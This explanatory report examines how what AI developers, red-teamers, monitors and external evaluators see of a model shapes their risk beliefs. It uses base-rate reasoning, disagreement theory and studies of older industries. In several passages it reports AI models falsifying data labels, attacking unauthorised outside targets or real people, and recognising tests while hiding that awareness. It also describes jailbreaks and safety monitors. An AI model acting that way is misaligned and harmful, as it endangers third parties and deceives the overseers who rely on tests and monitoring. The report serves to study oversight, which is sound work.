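# How exposure to model behaviour shapes risk beliefs among AI developers and evaluators

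## Who sees what of an AI model

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) models and people who test them disagree about how dangerous the models are. They disagree about AI in general, such as whether it could one day cause a catastrophe, and about particular models that a company is about to release. Both disagreements matter because companies and governments rely on these specialists when deciding what to release and with which safeguards.

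The specialists may disagree partly because they look at different things. A widely used model produces far more text and code than anyone could read, so each person judges it from the part they see, which depends largely on their job. A red-teamer, who tries to make the model fail in order to find its weaknesses, sees failures all day, while an analyst who measures how customers use the same model sees mostly ordinary requests.

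Exposure means the part of a model's behaviour that a person observes in their work, together with the process that selected it. The process matters as much as the behaviour observed, because fifty failures from a hundred deliberate attacks can look identical to fifty that a filter found among ten million conversations. The two sets differ in their denominator, the total number of uses needed to turn a count of failures into a rate, or base rate, such as failures per million conversations. Many people who work on a model have a count without a denominator, or a denominator for the wrong kind of use.

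### One model from training to public use

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a document on how they trained and tested it. Readers can use OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to follow one model through most of the groups that handled it. The card is OpenAI's own account, and it covers testers much better than it covers product staff.

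Training researchers see the model before it is finished, as a series of checkpoints, or saved versions, working on tasks that the researchers chose. They can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool-using activity, including during training, with a system that pages staff who can stop a run. Training researchers can also see trends that a later tester would miss, such as the growth during training of the model's ability to control what its chain of thought reveals. Because they can count their runs, they can calculate how often a behaviour occurs, but only in training exercises, none of which were set by customers.

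Employees were the next to use Astra. It had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within what its users and developer intend. Its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Outsiders see little of this stage at any developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should tell them more, partly so that third parties can track jumps in capability.

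The clearest rate in the card comes from this internal stage. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, had Astra produce a new last turn with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade the result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags were common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra. These figures have an exact denominator, but they count flags, not failures, since a monitor can miss things. OpenAI also warns that the results reflect internal use more than public use.

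Internal red-teamers had access to the model's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which no outside interface offers. One measured portion of their automated attacks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The red-teamers found new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its rules forbid, and the company then added mitigations. Red-teamers know how many attacks they ran and can therefore calculate a success rate, but that rate has little bearing on ordinary use because they designed the attacks to succeed.

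Two of OpenAI's results for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how widely such numbers can differ. In one test, staff planted an off-limits target next to some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and switched off the cyber safeguards to see whether the model would attack it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. In the simulated office work, Sol drew a serious flag on 0.135% of tasks. These figures do not conflict, because the two tests measure different conduct, but a colleague who had seen only the first would have a very different impression of Sol from one who had seen only the second.

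Product staff, who build, ship and measure the products through which customers use a model, see the released version with its safeguards on, for as long as it stays on sale. They can tell from the company's logs how many times the model is used, but they have a poor idea of how many of those uses go wrong, because many failures come to light only when a user complains or a metric moves. Complaints are also a skewed sample. When OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it cautioned that error rates in everyday use should be much lower.

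Misuse and monitoring teams also deal with the released model, but software filters what reaches them. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological or cybersecurity content and passes what it catches to a second model, which can block the reply. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. A separate monitor, which does not run on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, checks for signs that the model itself is overstepping its instructions. The human reviewer therefore reads a queue of the worst cases. The queue alone does not show how rare these cases are, though the company could work that out. Because of privacy commitments, a detailed explanation of why the system stopped a conversation is not always available.

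External evaluators, people or bodies outside the developer that test a model or review its risk assessment, had less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for three days and could read the chain of thought on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Although Apollo knew the exact number of runs, it declined to treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had little time and the model's output often mentioned that it might be under test (evaluation awareness).

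An evaluator's impression of a model also depends on its specialism. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware and saw it solve 86, some of them through previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, tested a configuration with safeguards and saw it refuse 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and answer 95.3% of the harmless ones. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see the stage at which the safeguards blocked an attack, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could see more, found new jailbreaks. The two groups may have faced different versions of the safeguards and applied different criteria, so their results are only weak evidence that access made the difference.

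Government institutes have a public mandate, but they depend on the developer's consent much as other external evaluators do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI ran short of time to study how easily Astra could evade monitoring in longer tasks. With an earlier model, GPT-5.5, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many requests after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI reported a fix, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The version an institute tests may therefore differ from the one the public gets. A developer can also refuse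 pre-release testing altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Ordinary users see the released model, with every safeguard on, and only in their own conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped guide, puts the number of people using the leading systems each week at 700 million or more. A user can count the bad answers they receive but can't tell how typical those answers are.

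The table compares the groups. Its entries for product staff and ordinary users are based on what these people do, not on OpenAI's account.

| Group | Version | Inputs | Time | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Successive checkpoints | Training tasks | Throughout training | Known, for training tasks |
| Internal red-teamers | Pre-release and released, with chain of thought | Attacks built to succeed | Before and after release | Known, for attacks only |
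| Product staff | Released, safeguards on | Ordinary use, complaints | As long as the product runs | Known, but many failures go unseen |
| Misuse and monitoring teams | Released, safeguards on | Flagged conversations and accounts | As long as the product runs | Available to the company, absent from the queue |
| External evaluators | Near-final version or test configuration | Their own tests | Days to weeks | Known, for their tests only |
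| Government institutes | Test version, if the developer agrees | Their own tests, often simulated | Days to weeks | Known, for their tests only |
| Ordinary users | Released, safeguards on | Their own requests | Open-ended | Unknown beyond their own use |

### How much access external evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, model information and time, which vary separately.

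Model access ranges from none before release to white-box access, which exposes all the internal computations. Black-box and grey-box access fall in between. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, or the right to train it further on one's own data. Model information covers training data, the deployed product's settings, and the developer's own test results and safety measures. The time allowed ranges from none, or less than a week, to more than 20 business days.

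From these ingredients the paper builds three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can also query versions without safety training and switch the input and output filters off.
- AL2 adds grey-box tools, such as further training and the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, along with a detailed description of the developer's own test methods.
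- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The levels have similar time requirements. AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days and AL3 requires more, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Apollo's three days with Astra would fall short of even AL1's time requirement, although Apollo could read the chain of thought, as AL1 requires. The private red-teamers could see blocking decisions, which is on the AL2 list. One developer can thus give different testers of the same model different levels of access, and a single label for "external access" would hide that.

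Evaluators given three weeks or less to test a model tend to find the obvious weaknesses but have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. They may therefore miss a dangerous capability, or overstate one when a second run would have corrected the error. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trials of a newer arrangement, in which embedded assessors work inside the developer with access close to that of its staff.

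### What stays inside the developer

An information asymmetry exists when one party has relevant evidence that another lacks. Bengio and colleagues list what AI developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems found during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and the protection of intellectual property. Outsiders cannot get around it by building their own copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

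*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over automated systems and identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who challenge them: the model, data, documentation, logs of use after deployment, expertise, compute (computing power) and infrastructure. It calls the logs the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice. Logs also record total use, which is needed to calculate how often failures occur. Tests are a weak substitute for logs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

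The last three items on the list are easy to overlook. Two people with the same access to a model's files may still have different exposure to its behaviour if only one has the computing power and tools to run 200,000 GPU-hours of attacks.

Cen and colleagues think one kind of access can often make up for another. A litigant without access to the model's internals, for example, might reach the same point with logs, queries and enough compute. The January taxonomy argues the opposite, on the ground that some flaws, such as hidden backdoors, are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with extensive documentation. They probably disagree because they consider different tasks. A litigant has a specific claim to prove and can look for another way to prove it, whereas a safety evaluator is searching for problems that nobody has yet described.

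### Risk beliefs and four explanations for them

A risk belief is a person's judgement of the likelihood and severity of harm from a model or from AI in general, stated as a probability where possible. This definition follows the safety tradition, as does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which adopts an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper contrasts this with a broader standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under the broader definition, a late product launch is also a risk, so colleagues who use the word in different senses can argue about risk even when they agree about the model.

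Ziosi and colleagues draw a more important distinction between risk analysis, which means estimating how likely a harm is and what its consequences would be, and risk evaluation, which means deciding whether that much risk is acceptable. Two employees who see 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks may disagree about whether the monitor missed cases, or whether the rate would hold for the public, and more evidence could settle that. Or they may agree on every figure but disagree about whether to release the model or wait. Seeing the same data would not obviously resolve this second kind of disagreement. Exposure should mainly affect the first kind, and studies that only ask people whether they are "worried" do not separate the two.

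Official statements can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" with its model Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its risk belief changed in response to new evidence, but the size of the change is unclear because neither label has a fixed probability.

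If red-teamers, product staff and outside evaluators turn out to hold different risk beliefs, exposure is one of four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The exposure explanation is that people come to differ in their beliefs about risk because of what they see at work. If someone changed roles within the same company, with the same pay and prospects, and their risk estimates then moved towards those of their new colleagues, that would be telling evidence for this explanation.

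The difference in risk beliefs may exist before people start work, because worried people seek out safety testing and confident people seek out product work. If so, new recruits to the two kinds of job would disagree on their first day about as much as colleagues who have been there for years.

Incentives may also influence risk estimates. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That pressure may affect what employees say, or even what they let themselves believe. Evaluators have incentives too, since finding problems justifies their work. This explanation would gain support if people's estimates changed when their answers became anonymous, or when they sold their shares, without any new evidence about the model.

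Prior worldview could explain the differences if people interpret evidence according to views they already hold, whatever their job. Someone who has long expected advanced AI to go badly may take the 34 flags as an early warning, while someone who expects engineers to manage the problems may take them as a good result. This explanation would gain support if members of a single team, looking at the same logs, disagreed as widely as people in different teams do, and if their general views from before they entered the field predicted how they disagreed.

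## What theory predicts when people see different samples

The exposure explanation works only if what people see at work can make their risk beliefs differ without any effect from incentives, worldview or choice of job. An invented example shows that it can. Suppose a chatbot fails harmfully, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and in 20% of a red team's attempts to provoke it. An analyst reads 50,000 random ordinary conversations. A red-teamer makes 1,000 attempts. A monitoring team watches all public use of the model, which is 100 million conversations a day. All of them are careful and honest.

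### One model, three impressions

The analyst will probably see no failures. Each conversation is harmless with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all 50,000 are harmless is 0.99999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.61. Reading them all at a minute each would take about five months of full-time work. The red-teamer will collect about 200 failures, rarely fewer than 175 or more than 225. The monitoring team will see about 1,000 failures a day from the same model.

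Chance also exposes people who do the same job to different numbers of failures. Of 100 analysts who each read a different 50,000 conversations, about 61 would see no failure, 30 would see one and 9 would see two or more. Disagreement within a team is therefore weak evidence for the worldview explanation unless the team members have read the same logs.

If the analyst reports that the model almost never fails and the red-teamer that it fails one time in five, both are right about what they saw. A release decision depends on the failure rate in real use, p, which combines the two figures:

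p = q × 0.2 + (1 − q) × p0

Here p0 is the failure rate in ordinary conversations (0.00001), and q is the share of real conversations that resemble an attack. The table shows how much the results depend on q.

| Share of real use that resembles an attack (q) | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Failures per day in 100 million conversations | Chance of seeing none in 50,000 random conversations |
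|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 1,020 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 100 | 201 | 201,000 | Practically zero |

Once the analyst and the red-teamer have exchanged figures, they have little left to dispute about the model itself, but they can still disagree about q, which depends on how often users attack it. Red-teaming can't reveal q because the red-teamer chose how many attacks to make. It can also change overnight without any change to the model, for example when someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum.

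The formula doesn't account for differences between attackers or for repeated attempts. The 20% comes from one red team, and real attackers may be less skilled or have more time. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Two colleagues could therefore agree on both p and q and still quote very different numbers, because one counts failures per conversation and the other counts attackers who eventually succeed.

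### What zero failures can exclude

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A failure rate p produces n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That probability falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would produce no failures in n trials less than one time in twenty. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to physicians in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, because a surgeon with no complications in a few dozen patients also has to estimate risk without having seen a failure.

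For the analyst's 50,000 conversations, the bound is 6 in 100,000, six times the true rate. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 clean conversations. The record is even weaker evidence that the model never fails. An analyst who initially thought "never" and "1 in 100,000" equally likely should raise the probability of "never" from 50% to only about 62% after 50,000 clean conversations.

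The clean record does put an upper limit on q, provided the analyst's sample came from all real use and not just ordinary use. If p is below 6 in 100,000 and ordinary failures make up 1 of the 6, attacks can cause at most 5 failures per 100,000 conversations. At a 20% success rate, no more than 25 conversations in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000, resemble an attack. A red-teamer who had assumed that 1% of use was hostile would have to abandon that estimate. But the analyst's five months without a failure are still compatible with a rate of 1 in 4,000, which at 100 million conversations a day would mean 25,000 attacks a day, of which 5,000 succeed.

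The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every failure and that the sample covers the cases that matter. An analyst who notices only half the failures has to double the bound, to 12 in 100,000. Coverage is harder to correct for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company searched for hacking tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed.

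Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but one can't apply the rule of three directly to all 481 million transcripts, because they include training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking, where such a break-in may not have been possible. The result also depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude. Choosing a denominator is a similar problem in incident data generally.

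### Whether an exchange of views ends the disagreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people, such as the analyst and the red-teamer, start with the same probabilities (their priors), and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

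The proof starts with the set of all situations that are still possible given only what is common knowledge. The analyst's private evidence divides this set into parts, and the analyst knows which part contains the true situation. If it is common knowledge that the analyst's probability for the event is, say, 10%, it must be 10% in every part, so the event's probability over the whole set is also 10%. The same argument applies to the red-teamer, whose evidence divides the same set differently. Since the event has only one probability over the whole set, the two figures must match.

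Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin. Two people think every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and estimates it at 1/3. When they announce their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a second version, each may toss several times without knowing how many tosses the other has had. One gets three heads and a tail, and the other gets three tails and a head. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither can tell whether the other's estimate is based on one toss or four, and each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. The theorem implies that they would still reach agreement if they kept announcing revised estimates, but one exchange may not be enough.

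A red-teamer who hears "the risk is very low" from a product team is in much the same position as the second pair, because they have an estimate but don't know how many conversations it is based on. Even knowing each other's exact figures may not be enough for two people to agree. In an example from Aumann, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and both know this, but they still disagree because the second can't be sure that the first knows about the 1/3.

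The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw a strong conclusion from the theorem. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted on the economics site Econlib, they argue that another person's opinion summarises what they know so well that learning it should remove any disagreement due to different information. Aumann was more cautious. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, and he considered two possible reasons, that their priors differ or that each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning. The psychologist Amos Tversky had also suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information.

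These assumptions correspond fairly closely to the rival explanations for disagreement about AI risk. The worldview explanation proposes that people have different priors. Incentives undermine trust, and without trust, announced estimates don't become common knowledge. A red-teamer who suspects a company of publishing only its favourable tests (economists call this selective disclosure) will discount its figures. If two colleagues trust each other, pool everything they have seen and still disagree, exposure may still be the cause.

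People who see different samples may still disagree after pooling them if they don't agree on how to interpret the evidence. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models two people with different priors who watch the same endless series of signals. If both are certain how the signals relate to the truth, their beliefs eventually merge. If they are unsure, they may never agree, and the shared evidence can even drive them further apart.

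People who see the same test results can still come to disagree about risk if they interpret those results differently. Suppose an analyst and a red-teamer run the same tests until they know for certain that the model misbehaves in 2% of them, and both start with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous in real use. The red-teamer thinks that dangerous models tend to behave well under test, and so considers a 2% rate four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The analyst thinks that tests are built to provoke trouble, and so considers it four times as likely from a safe model. The red-teamer ends at 80% and the analyst at 20%. Further tests would not narrow this gap, because both already know the rate and disagree only about what it implies.

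*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), by the same economists, shows that in some models even a vanishingly small doubt about how to interpret the evidence leaves a substantial disagreement that no amount of data removes. This can happen when the shared record is one that a person had thought nearly impossible whatever the truth was, because that person's conclusion then depends on which of two unlikely explanations seems less unlikely. The disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks if people's uncertainty has thin tails, as in the bell curve, but it can persist if the tails are thick, meaning that people give extreme surprises more probability.

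A dispute in October 2026 looks like a case of this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. More runs of the same test would not show which explanation was right.

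### Rare failures in reports and in daily work

Aumann and Acemoglu's group assume that people calculate correctly. Psychologists have found that people treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read its probability or learn it by experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, each of which drew a random outcome from one of the gambles. They could sample as often as they liked at no cost before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

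In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds but only 28% of those who had sampled outcomes. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of the samplers. In both problems, the samplers chose as if the rare outcome mattered less to them than it did to the readers.

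Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare events, which is also how the analyst gets a clean record. The median student drew only 15 times from the two gambles together. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% outcome has a 48% chance of never seeing that outcome. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = Sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that such unlucky samples explained the result and that people who sampled had no special tendency to neglect rare events they knew about.

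Later evidence partly supports the view that small samples cause the description-experience gap, which is the difference between the choices people make when they read the odds and when they learn them by sampling. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained in studies that had nearly eliminated sampling error. Its size also depended on the kind of choice, such as whether one option had a guaranteed outcome.

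More importantly for risk beliefs, these experiments measure choices, and a person can choose as if an event were negligible while stating a fairly high probability for it. *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) found that people overestimated the probability of rare events while giving them too little weight in their choices. The research suggests that an analyst who has read months of clean transcripts will be readier to release a model than an outsider who has only read "1 in 100,000" in a system card, even if both would state the same probability. In Ziosi and colleagues' terms, experience may affect risk evaluation more than risk analysis. But release decisions are very different from small gambles, and a product team usually has reports as well as experience.

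The availability heuristic predicts an error in the opposite direction for people who have seen vivid failures. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. They had heard each name once, but the famous ones were easier to recall.

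A red-teamer can recall 200 failures, many of them dramatic, and may overestimate how often such failures happen to customers. Both lines of research predict that the red-teamer will worry more than an analyst who has seen no failures. Their predictions differ for the 30 analysts in 100 who see exactly one. If that failure was shocking, the availability heuristic predicts that it will dominate their estimate. Research on decisions from experience suggests that they will mostly act as if it had not happened, especially after thousands of uneventful conversations.

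### Models that notice the observer

The model in the example fails at fixed rates, whether or not it is being tested. Real models may not, because they may recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, drawing on a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score was roughly how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each of the three closed-model families scored highest.

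An observer's own writing can be a cue to a model that it is being evaluated. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models explicitly told they were in real use still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were under evaluation. Text in the style of AI researchers raised these figures by 13% to 27%. A red-teamer who writes like a researcher may therefore see somewhat different behaviour from what customers see.

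Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks, makes a test more realistic but has limits. Li and colleagues found that how much a real conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model had written the replies. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with another model did not remove this effect.

The newest models notice tests very often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, draws on the institute's testing of models before release. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When Anthropic released the model in November, it said that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models and that this made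 its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so Anthropic also examined the model's internal computations for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

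A variant of the earlier formula shows why more tests don't solve the problem. Let s be the share of tests in which the model acts as if under test, rT its failure rate when it does so, and rD its failure rate otherwise. An evaluator then measures

t = s × rT + (1 − s) × rD

Suppose that s is 0.96, that the model never fails when it acts as if under test, and that it fails in 1 of 1,000 real uses. The failure rate the evaluator observes will settle at 1 in 25,000. More tests will make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 1 in 1,000. The rule of three fails here too, since ten million tests without a failure would limit t but might leave rD almost unconstrained. The 0.96 is only an illustration, because the 96% in the Institute's test counts episodes in which the model considered whether it was being tested, and nobody has shown that its behaviour changed in all of them.

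An evaluator could in principle exclude the episodes in which a model suspects it is being tested and study the rest, but models often don't disclose that suspicion. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

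Researchers can also alter a model's internal computations so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing the model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. If so, tests that the model recognises would make it look safer than it is. This method requires white-box access, which few outside evaluators have.

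Other evidence suggests the opposite, that a model may behave worse in a test than with customers if it believes nothing in the test is real. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Still, they advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, partly because Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

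Recognising a test may also have little effect on a model's behaviour either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that stated they were under test behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the size or direction of the effect.

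### Which way each mechanism pushes beliefs

People who reason correctly and know how their sample was selected should not, on average, become more worried by red-teaming or less worried by reading ordinary transcripts. A new red-teamer knows that the job is to provoke failures. If they could foresee that a month of it would leave them more worried, they should be more worried already. Their worry should change only when the results surprise them, for example if 20% of their attempts succeed when they expected 5%, and surprises can go in either direction. For people who reason this way, theory predicts that seeing different samples will widen the spread of beliefs, but not which role will be more worried.

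Theory predicts which way people will err when they forget how their sample came about. A red-teamer who treats attacks as typical use will overestimate the risk to customers, and an analyst who treats 50,000 clean conversations as proof of safety will underestimate it. The availability heuristic also leads the red-teamer to overestimate the risk. Research on decisions from experience predicts that product staff will give rare failures less weight than people who know of them from reports, and that this difference will be clearer in their decisions than in their stated probabilities. The certainty trough, a pattern from older industries, would predict that committed users trust a technology more than its makers do.

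The theories conflict about monitoring teams. Team members read failures all day, which should make failures easy to recall, but they can also look up the total number of conversations. Their estimates should be higher than the analyst's if they rely mainly on memory, and close to the true rate if they use that total.

Aumann's theorem predicts that when people exchange estimates and trust each other, their estimates will converge, but not whose will move further. Acemoglu and his colleagues' result predicts that some disagreement may survive the exchange, but not who will be more worried. Evaluation awareness should make everyone who relies on tests less certain, but whether it should make them more worried depends on whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test.

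## What studies of older industries found

Theory does not settle whether the people who see the most of a technology will worry about it more or less than others. Older industries offer some evidence. The makers, users, overseers and critics of nuclear missiles, climate models, the space shuttle and industrial chemicals often disagreed about how far to trust the technology.

### The certainty trough

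MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it. His own evidence came from nuclear weapons. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he had followed the guidance of strategic missiles through a succession of weapons and interviewed many of the people who designed them.

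A missile's accuracy determined whether it could destroy an enemy missile in its silo, but nobody had ever fired a long-range missile in a nuclear war. American crews tested theirs by firing them from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, through different weather and a slightly different gravitational field. Wartime accuracy therefore had to be extrapolated from the tests, and people disagreed about how far to trust the estimates.

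MacKenzie drew a curve showing how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from the place where engineers produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, low among committed users, and higher again among outsiders who are alienated from the enterprise or committed to a rival technology.

The makers are uncertain because they know how many judgement calls went into an accuracy figure, such as which test flights to count and how to explain a miss. Committed users, such as officers and officials whose plans depend on the missile, receive the figure without that history and have strong reasons to believe it. The outsiders in the missile case included supporters of crewed bombers, which competed with missiles for funding. They distrusted the organisations that supplied the figures and had a motive to look for weaknesses.

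In this account, exposure can explain why makers and users differ, since makers see evidence that users don't. It explains much less about the outsiders, whose doubts come from loyalty and distrust. The horizontal axis therefore combines how much people see with whose side they are on, and a person can be close on one measure and far away on the other.

MacKenzie calls the curve schematic. It has no units, and he did not plot it from a survey. It suggests which group will be most confident, but not by how much. When a group doesn't fit the curve, a critic can usually make it fit by changing the group's position on the axis.

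### Makers who trust their own models

Myanna Lahsen concluded in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that people who build climate models are sometimes less able than some users to identify a model's shortcomings. She observed and interviewed the builders of general circulation models, which are computer models that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate, and the atmospheric scientists they work with. Her conclusion disputes the idea, also implied by the trough, that makers are the best judges of what they make.

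At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, the critics were mostly meteorologists trained in analysing observed weather, who would have liked to check the models. They complained to Lahsen of a "fortress mentality" among the modellers, in a passage quoted in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006). One group of modellers joked about a button that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with their model. The joke may show overconfidence, or it may show discomfort about the disagreement.

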